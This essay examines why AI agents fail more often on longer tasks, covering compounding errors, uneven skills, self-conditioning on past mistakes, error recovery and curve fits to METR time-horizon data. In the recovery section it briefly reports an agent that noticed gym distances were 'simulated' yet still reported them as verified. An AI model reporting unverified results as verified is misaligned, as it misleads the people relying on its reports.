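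Short tasks require little judgment. A programming job that takes a person one minute, such as writing a ten-line function, has a clear goal and is easy to check. An eight-hour job involves design choices, and a month-long one may involve working out what a client wants or writing code that other people can maintain. If models have worse judgment than people who can write code equally well, they will fall further behind as tasks get longer. But on tasks that a computer scores, poor judgment matters only when it leads to a badly chosen experiment or a program that fails the test.

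A lack of narrow expertise is a less convincing explanation. Many of METR's long tasks are in cryptography or machine learning and require practical know-how that is hard to find with a search engine. But models seem to know both fields well, so a lack of expertise probably explains few of their failures there. It could matter more in occupations where people learn the work from colleagues and rarely write it down.

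Agents may also be bad at managing time. Someone with eight hours to improve a machine-learning model has to decide how long to spend on each experiment and when to give up on an approach, which writing a short function doesn't require. Models are poor at estimating how long their own work takes, and they often persist with a failing approach.

Length alone could make a task harder, even for an agent that has every skill the task requires. Developers probably train models mostly on short tasks, which are easier to create and cheaper to run. A task that runs to tens of millions of tokens would then be unlike anything in the model's training, and the model may become less competent at everything.

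The software engineer Steve Newman makes the fullest case that larger projects need new skills, in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts). In 2005, he and two friends took about four months to build the first version of what became Google Docs. They could keep the whole system in their heads and dealt with problems as they came up. In 2011 he founded Scalyr, whose engineers spent ten years, or roughly 100 person-years of work, on a system for analysing data from web applications.

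Scalyr's software ran on thousands of servers, so its engineers could never have kept up by fixing faults one by one. They had to review a month's problems to find a single change that would eliminate a category of them. When the company lost its largest customer, they spent months choosing a new direction and then years rebuilding the system around it. Newman believes that he could not have done this in 2005, and that some of the habits that helped him then would have got in the way.

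He also disputes that a project can be split among separate agents. An engineer who finishes one part has usually learned something about the rest, such as a quirk in the data, a useful way to test the code, or a hint that the overall plan is wrong. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, the other agents don't get those lessons. Meyerson and colleagues could give every move of the Towers of Hanoi to a fresh copy of a model because the model doesn't need to learn anything from earlier moves to make later ones.

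Newman quotes an unpublished forecast that takes the opposite view. Its author expects that once an agent can plan, break down a task and correct its mistakes, it will move quickly to longer tasks, because these use the same skills repeatedly. A reader who has worked on language-model research replied to the essay that projects in that field usually last three or four months and that even the major ones can often be split up. If so, AI companies could automate much of their research with agents that lack the skills Scalyr required.

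Newman's evidence is two projects from one career, and they differed in more than size. Scalyr also required coordinating dozens of engineers and rescuing a business, which an AI system working on a large program might not have to do. His argument is about projects far longer than any task METR has used, so METR's results cannot yet show whether he is right.

After almost any failure, someone can name a missing skill that would have prevented it, so the explanation needs a separate test. One test is whether the agent also fails at the same kind of step in a short task. A short task can test whether an agent notices contradictory requirements, but it is much harder to isolate the ability to notice, over six months, that its way of working has stopped being effective.

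### When one weak step spoils the whole

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses a similar formula to model production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other parts had worked.

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It models output as the product of how well each task is done, so one low number lowers the total output. For an agent working through a sequence of tasks, each number is the probability that it succeeds at one task. The agent will be bad at working independently if its success rate on any task is low by human standards, even if it is superhuman at the rest.

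Suppose a job has three parts. An AI system succeeds at each of the first two 99% of the time and at the last 30% of the time, while a person succeeds at each of the three 90% of the time. The AI system completes the whole job 29% of the time and the person 73%. If the AI system does the first two parts and the person does the last, they succeed 88% of the time. With the work divided this way, a system with uneven skills is very useful. Coey points out that someone who judges it by its weakest skill will underestimate it.

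The division works only if the parts can be separated. If whoever does the second part must also do the third, the person is the better choice for both, and the success rate drops to 80%. Coey calls jobs messy when their parts are bundled like this. AI adds little if each bundle mixes things it does well with things it does badly.

Even writing an email can be hard to separate from the rest of a person's work. A 2025 essay from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked why people still write their own emails, when most take much less than an hour and the best models could already complete hour-long software tasks half the time. The essay used emails its author had received as examples. To answer one about a job, an AI system would have to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would have to know what had been said. A request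 for feedback on some research required expertise that he thought the AI lacked.

Writing the text is the easy part of each reply, and it depends on the other parts. The AI mostly lacked information, though, and only the request for feedback clearly exposed a missing skill. The two problems look the same from outside, because an agent that does not know its user's schedule will fail at every attempt, just as it would if it lacked a skill. Access to a calendar fixes the first problem immediately but not the second. Some of the missing information is also hard to supply. Giving an AI system everything its user has said in person would require recording those conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

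The essay also argues that automating every one-second task would not automate the whole economy, even though every longer task consists of seconds. Each one-second piece depends on what came before, and it is hard to tell which piece caused a bad result.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose an agent can do eight steps of a ten-step job. If the two it cannot do come last, it can do eight in a row before a person takes over. If they are the third and the sixth, its longest unbroken run is four steps, and a person has to intervene twice. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found signs of this in how people already use AI. AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring steps, and people use it more in jobs where the steps that suit it are next to each other.

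The O-ring model explains why a skill gap would do so much damage, but none of this economics shows that agents have such gaps. Multiplying the success rates of different tasks gives a formula of the same form whether every rate is 99% or one of them is 30%.

### What uneven skills predict about progress

If one weak skill limits an agent, its time horizon should jump when it acquires that skill. Suppose the lopsided agent works in a field where one step in every hundred is hard. It has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 100 steps. Halving its error rate on routine steps would extend that length by less than one step, but raising its success rate on hard steps to 99.99%, the same as on routine ones, would extend it to about 6,900 steps.

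Uneven skills could still produce the fairly steady growth in METR's horizons, because each horizon comes from a curve fitted to many different tasks. If those tasks depend on different skills, a model that acquires one new skill will pass a few more of them, and its fitted horizon will lengthen slightly. Sudden gains on individual tasks can therefore add up to a smooth trend. The jumps should be easier to see in a narrow set of tasks that share one difficulty.

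Uneven skills can also improve gradually. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats what a model knows as points scattered along a line. The model is reliable near a point and less reliable in the middle of a gap. Gans compares this to a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the average span length at a random point on the bridge is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a user's questions land in wide gaps more often than one would expect from the average gap.

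Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the long spans still make up 80% of it. If larger models fill in their knowledge like this, they become more reliable at everything while their abilities stay just as uneven in relative terms. Gans's users ask one question at a time, but an agent on a long task has to cross many spans, so its horizon would grow gradually as the widest spans shrank.

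A firmer prediction is that an agent's horizon should differ between fields, even for tasks that take people equally long. As an extreme example, chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or even days at chess, according to a rough calculation in Epoch AI's essay. Horizons should also grow at different rates, depending on which gaps developers close. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on work a computer can check may make models' skills more uneven, though they did not test this. If it does, horizons in software and mathematics could pull further ahead of those in work that only a person can judge.

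A sudden change in how much people use AI would be weaker evidence of a newly acquired skill. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that when the quality of the final product depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, businesses may automate several tasks at once even though the technology improves smoothly. Businesses can also rearrange the work. Coey expects them to build new sequences of tasks from steps that AI does better than people. An agent could then start working independently for much longer without any improvement in its weakest skills.

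## Errors that cause further errors, and recovery from them

Under both explanations, an agent's chance of getting a step right depends only on the agent and the kind of step. But it may also depend on what has already happened in the run. For example, an agent that misreads a date early on may plan everything else around the wrong day. If an agent's program crashes on its first test, however, the agent learns within seconds that something is wrong and can fix it.

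Agents will do worse on long tasks than the compounding formula predicts if their errors lead to further errors, and better if they repair their errors.

### A model of slips and repairs

Suppose an agent is always either on track or off track. At each step, an agent on track goes off track with probability a, and an agent off track gets back on with probability b. The task succeeds if the agent is on track at the end. If a is 1% and b is zero, the agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, as in the compounding formula.

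An agent that immediately fixes nine slips in ten and never fixes the tenth completes 90% of 100-step tasks. If c is the share of slips that the agent repairs, the chance of success over N steps is:

success = (1 − a(1 − c))^N

Cutting the slip rate tenfold has the same effect as cutting the share of unrepaired slips tenfold. For example, raising the share of slips that get repaired from 90% to 99% helps as much as raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9%.

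Repairs may also take time. Suppose an agent on track has a 1% chance of slipping at each step (a = 0.01). It can recover from any slip, but has only a 10% chance of doing so at each step (b = 0.10), so a repair takes ten steps on average. Slips and repairs eventually balance, when the share of runs on track times a equals the share off track times b. The share on track then stays at b/(a + b) = 0.10/0.11, or about 91%, however long the task becomes.

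| Repairs, with a 1% slip rate | Success after 100 steps | Success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half of all slips, immediately | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine slips in ten, immediately | 90% | 37% |
| Every slip, after ten steps on average | 91% | 91% |

The agents in the last two rows succeed almost equally often on 100-step tasks, but on 1,000-step tasks one succeeds more than twice as often as the other. On very long tasks, success depends most on how often an agent makes an error it will never undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's run as a series of moves among several working states until the agent reaches either success or a fatal failure, neither of which it can leave.

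An error can still do harm after the agent has repaired it, because it stays in the context and models tend to make more errors when their context contains their own earlier ones. This tendency is called self-conditioning. Suppose the first error triples the agent's error rate, from 1% to 3% per step. If each repair still takes ten steps on average, the share of runs on track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.03), or 77%, compared with 91% at the original error rate. If repairs also take twice as long, the share settles at 63%.

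Noticing and repairing errors is a skill that an agent may lack. For example, an agent might fix every program that crashes but never question a program that runs and gives a wrong answer. Even if its errors were random, this skill gap would leave some of them uncorrected. Small errors and uneven skills would then both contribute to the same failure, and training the agent to check its answers would help it on long tasks even if it made errors as often as before.

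### Errors planted in a model's history

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues is the clearest test of self-conditioning. They designed the task so that neither poor planning nor missing knowledge could explain a failure. The sequence of words served as the plan, and the prompt supplied the number for each word, so the model only had to look up the numbers and add them.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, with 100 runs each. Larger models lasted more turns. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried forward do not by themselves explain the decline in accuracy per turn.

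The models were almost perfect at adding pairs of numbers, and at looking up numbers when they did nothing else. They slowly got worse when they had to add each new number to their own previous total, and they did even worse on the full task. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of a changing total while doing something else. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which used the same Qwen3 models, found that they could keep a simpler record, a written counter that increased by one at each step. But inserting extra blocks of text into the context disrupted the counter much more than it disrupted the work on the current item.

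Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because errors accumulated in it. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. The effect was smaller in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct. But the models, including the three largest, became less accurate as the researchers planted more errors in the history.

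The researchers suggest that this comes from training, which teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation of its context. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples to imitate.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also varied how much of a model's earlier answer was correct, this time in longer pieces of text, and again found that errors there lowered the accuracy of what followed. Errors anywhere in the answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten items. Accuracy also fell with length when the share of errors stayed the same, so both earlier errors and length reduced accuracy.

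Self-conditioning matters less on tasks that a single error ruins, and should do more damage in ordinary work, where an agent can still recover after an error.

### Models that reason before answering

In the results described so far, the models had to answer immediately. When the researchers let the Qwen3 models reason first, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Gemma 3 models that were asked to think step by step still made more errors after a faulty history. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation.

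The software also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the history, so the model started each turn mostly afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, Sinha and colleagues found that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers. These models seem to have avoided the effect of past errors by ignoring them. That works for a running total, because the model can recompute it from the words, which are all still in the context. But an agent that has overwritten a customer's address can't recover this way, because the wrong address is now in the database.

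Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words, given all at once, that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the compounding formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro's result corresponds to about one error in 540 steps and GPT-5's to about one in 9,800.

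All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents now usually reason before they act. The simplest form of self-conditioning, where a model copies the pattern of its own wrong answers, may therefore be less of a problem now. The experiment does not show whether reasoning also protects agents whose errors have changed their files or plans.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading descriptions of failed runs on three benchmarks. They estimated that something resembling it caused about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). In most of these cases, an agent repeated an earlier mistake until the run collapsed. But an agent that lacks the skill to avoid a mistake will also repeat it. Researchers can separate these two causes by planting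 errors in the history, but not by reading failed runs.

The obvious remedies had mixed results. Telling Gemma 3 models to check their previous total before each update helped at first, but the checking filled their context and they collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Majority voting helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly, although it had helped Meyerson and colleagues complete a million steps without an error. Voting probably worked better in their system because each vote came from a fresh copy of the model that had not seen the earlier moves.

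Removing old turns from the context worked better, but it is safe only if the agent will not need them again. In the running-total task, a model needs only the latest total from its history. *LEAD* (2026) tested long puzzles and found that separating the reasoning steps mattered more than shortening the context. Its method still keeps a little of the surrounding work, because a model that sees only one step cannot detect an error in an earlier one.

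### Accuracy that falls during a run

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tested nine models, most of them small or old, in 10,664 runs. The six open models range from a version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, and the commercial ones are GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models had to keep account balances up to date, follow a variable through a series of assignments, edit a string of characters, or use a tool to follow a hidden chain of links.

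One study tested nine models on four kinds of task. In 28 of the 36 combinations, the success rate fell geometrically with the number of steps, as the compounding formula predicts. But the study compared this formula only with a straight line and a sudden collapse, so a curve with a slowly rising or falling hazard rate might have fitted better.

The study treats the fall in step accuracy during long runs, from 58% to 44%, as a rising hazard rate, but accuracy can fall while the hazard rate stays constant. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 80% afterwards. Its hazard rate, the risk of a first error, is 1% at every step. Its average accuracy still falls from 99% at the first step to 87% at the hundredth, because more and more runs already contain an error. Testing whether the hazard rate rises would require looking only at runs that are still free of errors.

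This may also explain how both results can be true. If the risk of a first error is constant and one error ruins a task, success will fall geometrically even while average accuracy declines.

The link-following task gives better evidence that risk can rise with length. Qwen2.5-72B always reached targets two or four links away and reached 87% of those eight links away. At a constant hazard rate, it would have reached 76% at sixteen links, but it reached only 13%. Each link requires the same kind of step, so the need for a new skill is unlikely to explain the drop. Errors earlier in the run or length alone could have caused it. Judging by the percentages, though, there were probably only about 15 runs for each length, and some of the results are strange. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 7% of targets at four links and 33% at sixteen.

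The study also found that success fell faster when the software shortened the context, even though the software carried the current state forward. This is the opposite of what happened when Sinha and colleagues removed old turns. The author attributes the faster decline to the models losing their own earlier reasoning, which they still needed. Cutting an agent's history removes useful work as well as errors.

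The study's projections for longer tasks are easy to misread, because they don't match what you get by multiplying its average per-step reliability of 61% across the steps. The study projects a 42% success rate for 8-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. For 100-step tasks it projects 24%, while the same calculation gives practically zero.

Averaging very different combinations of model and task can explain the gap. Suppose that 9 of the 36 combinations have a per-step reliability of 99.9%, 8 have 96% and the other 19 have 28%. Their average is 61%. If one calculates each combination's success rate separately and only then takes the average, the results are very close to the projections:

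| Steps | 61% reliability in the formula | Average over the 36 invented combinations | Study's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 41% | 42% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 37% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 34% | 33% |
| 30 | practically 0 | 31% | 30% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 23% | 24% |

The study describes a different calculation, applying the geometric formula to the mean reliability, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, almost all of the projected success at 100 steps comes from a few combinations that hardly ever fail. A developer whose own agent is 61% reliable per step should expect it to complete an eight-step task about once in 50 attempts. The averaged curve also flattens as tasks get longer, even though every combination in the example has a constant hazard rate. METR's results show a similar flattening.

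### Failures at the very beginning

*Beyond pass@1* tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks closer to ordinary work, in software engineering, web research and document processing. Their mean success rate was 76% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes and 52% on tasks that take more than 2 hours.

The researchers claim that success falls faster than compounding predicts. Part of their evidence is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the short tasks. They count a long task as four times the length of a short one, so compounding predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, on the long tasks, but the model completed 22.2%.

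However, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same formula predicts. For instance, it predicts that Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model would complete 30% of them, but the model completed 63%. If we count the longest tasks as eight times as long as the short ones, all ten models did better on them than the formula predicts.

The predicted completion rates depend heavily on the assumed task lengths. The researchers count a medium task as twice as long as a short one, but a 15-minute task is six times as long as a 2.5-minute one. With a factor of six, Qwen3 30B was predicted to complete 19% of medium tasks, but it completed 47.5%. Human time may also be the wrong measure of length. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. As tasks got longer, scores that give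 credit for partly finished work fell from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing and from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering.

In the early failures the researchers cite, the run ended before the agent completed the first of a task's three to six parts. For GLM-4.5 Air, such failures rose from 1% of runs on short tasks to 25% on the longest. The researchers see this as a direct sign that errors lead to more errors.

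This is weak evidence that errors accumulate, because an agent that has not finished the first part of a task cannot have carried errors into the next part. Errors could have accumulated within the first part, which is probably longer in a longer task, but the first part may also just be harder. The short tasks include converting a table from one file format to another, and the longest include combining five linked software specifications into one document and resolving their contradictions. An agent could fail at the start of a task like combining the specifications without having made any earlier error.

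The test software may have added to these failures. It ended a run if the agent made the same tool call three times within six steps or used up its allowance of 120,000 input tokens. Uncorrected errors often cause loops, and stopping a loop saves money but also removes the agent's chance to recover.

The study's measure of "meltdown", when an agent stops working coherently, has a similar problem. It tracks how varied the agent's tool use has become over five steps, and an agent crosses the threshold only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls. Normal work can cross it, such as listing a folder, reading a file, running a test and writing a correction. An agent stuck repeating one call never would. DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate on the longest tasks, at 19%, yet it was also one of the best models, perhaps because it used a wider range of tools.

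### How often agents recover

Some agents have the information they need to recover and don't use it. Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs. In 68 of them (72%), the system had seen or written something before the end that contradicted the mistake that led to failure. In 41 of those 68, no agent mentioned the contrary evidence. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

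Agents tried to respond to a problem in 34 of the runs. None of these attempts fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically an agent chose a new action but kept the mistaken belief behind the old one, so it soon got stuck again in a slightly different way. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem was already in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

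These figures can't show how often agents recover, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent repaired its errors and completed the task. Even in the failed runs it does include, people sometimes marked a real error as decisive when the agent had later fixed it and failed for another reason.

The labels are also uncertain, because Claude produced them alone and no one has yet measured how well people would agree with them. For 88 of the runs, other researchers had already marked the decisive mistake by hand, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases. The runs come from collections published in 2025, and the systems that produced them are older than today's agents. In 16 of the 29 runs by Microsoft's Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the system and the surrounding software issued an answer that no agent wrote, so the agents had no further chance to recover.

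A better estimate also requires successful runs. For *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and identified 1,403 errors in them. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. In one run, an agent looking for a flight mistakenly typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the error at the next step and, three steps later, reopened the airline's website to start again.

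The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%, often within a few steps. They recovered from 55% of errors in a set of tasks that included desktop programs, and from 33% in a set of web tasks, which were run with a different model and different software. On the first set, the model that made the most errors, almost two per run, recovered from 46% of them. The other two models made about one error per run or fewer, and recovered from 66% and 61% of them.

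In the slips-and-repairs model, repairing about half of all errors only doubles the length of task that an agent can complete half the time. An agent with a 1% slip rate would go from about 69 steps to 143. The comparison is rough, because some of the errors that agents left alone may have been harmless. Still, these agents could have improved a lot by repairing more of their errors, even if they made just as many.

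Duan and colleagues also found that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from a later one of the same type. This seems to be the opposite of self-conditioning, but both effects could be real. Uncorrected errors in the history may encourage more errors, while a successful repair gives the model an example to follow. However, their result is only a correlation. An agent that can fix a certain kind of error once can probably fix it again, whether or not it learned from the first repair.

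Agents seem much more likely to recover from an error when something alerts them to it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests whether agents can survive in a simulated world, most agents eventually recovered when the world rejected an action, though often only after many attempts. They did much worse when they got no signal that they had left out a step. For example, ten of the systems completed every stage of farming, but none went on to cook more than one kind of basic meal.

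An agent alerted to an error may still fail to recover. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulated faults in the computers that run a model. The faults sometimes garbled the model's tool calls, and agents still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of those runs. Some agents noticed that the intended change hadn't happened, and others compared the failed call with the tool's required format. These rates look much lower than those of Duan and colleagues, but here a run counts as a recovery only if the whole task succeeds.

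Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that asking a model to correct itself does not reliably improve its reasoning unless it has something external to check against. Agents would therefore recover from errors more easily in programming, where they can run tests, than in work such as market research, where a wrong conclusion may cause no visible problem for weeks. This would make them more reliable on long programming tasks, even if they made errors equally often in both fields.

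Noticing an error and fixing it are also separate abilities. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a test of both in recent models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An agent resumes one of its own failed runs partway through, with the full history but no warning that anything is wrong. The test separately records whether the agent recognises the problem and how much of the task it completes.

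Developers may find it hard to teach models self-correction by example. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The models barely improved, even on simple tasks, and when they caught an error of their own they often repeated it. The artificial mistakes were too different from the models' own. Wu and colleagues think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own mistakes, has worked better.

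## What the curve of success against task length can and cannot show

An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next hour of a task if it has not failed already. This rate would fall during a task if the agent learned from its work so far or got better at repairing its errors, and would rise if its errors led to more errors. METR's results seem well suited to testing which happens, because they show how success declines between tasks of a few seconds and tasks of more than 20 hours.

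### A curve with a changing hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying risks that change over time. Written in terms of T50, it is:

success = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

If the shape parameter k is 1, this is Ord's half-life formula, which has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. With a k of 0.6, the hazard rate is 24% lower after two hours than after one, and 60% lower after ten hours than after one.

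Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. Zhao gives Hamilton's estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February Hamilton repeated the analysis with METR's newer data, which included Claude Opus 4.5, and the results changed little. Stronger models did not have a lower k than weaker ones, but they differed in the curve's other number, which sets the overall level of the hazard rate.

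The value of k matters most far from T50. The table compares three workers who all complete two-hour tasks half the time.

| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The Weibull curve fits the data no better than METR's logistic curve. Each was the better fit for seven of the 14 AI models Hamilton compared, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The choice of curve hardly affects whether the hazard rate rises or falls, because METR's curve also has a falling hazard whenever its slope β is 1 or less.

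Ord gave up the constant hazard rate on 4 February. He gave little weight to how well a Weibull curve fit the data, because its extra adjustable number means it will always fit at least as well as a constant hazard. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. His old formula had therefore underestimated success on tasks longer than T50 and overestimated it on shorter ones.

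This also makes each extra nine of reliability take longer to reach. With a k of 0.6, going from 99% to 99.9% on tasks of a fixed length requires T50 to grow by a factor of 46 instead of ten, which is 5.5 doublings instead of 3.3. Those 5.5 doublings would take a little over three years at one doubling every seven months, or a little under two years at one every four months.

Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent T50 but only an average T80. He expected Hamilton's update to explain this with a k close to the human value, but the model's k was like that of other agents, while the overall level of its hazard rate resembled the human one. He suspected that the results for any one model were too noisy to explain the discrepancy.

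### What the ratio of T80 to T50 implies

In a Weibull curve, the ratio of T80 to T50 depends only on k:

T80/T50 = 0.32^(1/k)

A constant hazard gives a ratio of 0.32, and a lower ratio means a lower k. The formula gives a rough value of k for each pair of published horizons.

| | T50 | T80 | T80/T50 | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | | | 0.32 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 0.83 |
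| Claude Opus 4.5 (old tasks) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at most 0.19 | at most 0.69 |

The T80 for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Blockchain News, a weak source. With Naam's figure of 4 hours, the ratio could be as high as 0.25.

All the ratios are below 0.32, as Hamilton's results would suggest. By this calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 has an unusually low k, as Ord expected. But the calculation uses two points on METR's fitted curve, while Hamilton fitted all the model's results.

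METR also doesn't measure T80 separately. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that its logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve independently. As a result, a model that improves on tasks it completes 20% of the time can end up with a shorter T80.

Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its T50 from 12 hours to 9. Its T80 nearly doubled, to over two hours. The implied k rises from 0.49 to at least 0.75, so much of the apparent fall in the model's hazard rate depends on a few failures on tasks that take a person minutes.

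Errors in METR's task lengths also flatten the curve. If a task recorded as 15 minutes really takes an hour, agents will fail at it more often than its recorded length suggests. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A rough correction for these errors shortens Claude Opus 4.6's T50 to 7 hours 38 minutes, lengthens its T80 to 1 hour 16 minutes, and changes its k to 0.63. METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain.

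Even without such errors, METR has too few tasks to pin k down for one model. Its 95% confidence interval for the T50 of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If T80 stayed at 27 minutes, k could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.81. (T80 is uncertain as well, so this is only an illustration.)

In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (2026), Gabor Gulyas fitted curves with no assumed shape, requiring only that success never rise as tasks get longer. These curves predicted held-out results slightly better than the logistic curve did. For Claude Opus 4.5, they give a T50 of 3.7 hours and a T80 of 1.5 hours. The ratio of T80 to T50 is 0.41, which implies a k of about 1.3 and would mean a rising hazard rate. Across the 18 models in the paper, the implied k ranges from 0.4 for the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Differences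 that large between similar models are probably mostly noise.

METR's March note supports this suspicion. METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting the data by leaving out one group of related tasks at a time and predicting the results for that group. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures. A shared slope gives every model the same ratio of T80 to T50, about 0.19 in METR's version, which implies a k of 0.68. Chance alone may therefore explain Ord's puzzle.

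### Very reliable work

An 80% success rate is far too low for much useful work, but estimates for higher rates depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ord pointed out that the Weibull curve puts T99, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, at one-twentieth of the logistic curve's estimate, and that the data cannot show which is right. He slightly preferred the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible before considering the data.

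The gap between the two curves is sometimes smaller. In METR's fits for Claude Opus 4.6, the curves nearly agree on T50 and T80, and extending them to 99% success gives task lengths about 2.4 times apart. Giving all the models a shared slope makes a bigger difference than the choice of curve.

| Curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 | T50 | T80 | Implied T99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes | 8 seconds |
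| Logistic, with its own slope | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Logistic, with a shared slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 2 minutes |

The implied T99 thus varies sixteenfold between curves that METR found to predict about equally well, though the shared slope predicted slightly better. If the hazard were constant and T50 were 12 hours, T99 would be 10 minutes.

METR estimates that measuring T99 would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, but it has about 230 in all. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a T99 of zero.

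Real agents may have such a ceiling too. METR tried a curve in which agents fail 0.5% of the time however short the task, partly because people make mistakes about that often on trivial tasks. An agent like that would never reach 99.9% success, even if its T50 grew to a year.

### How constant risks can look like falling ones

Even if k is about 0.6, METR's data do not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

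Each task in METR's set has a single length, and an attempt counts only as a success or a failure, so the curve compares agents' results on short tasks with their results on different, longer ones. It shows what happens during a run only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a ten-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and points out that it cannot be tested with METR's data.

Even if the assumption holds, averaging over tasks can create a falling hazard rate that no task has. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy for an agent, with a constant hazard of 0.2 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2 per hour. The success rates are then:

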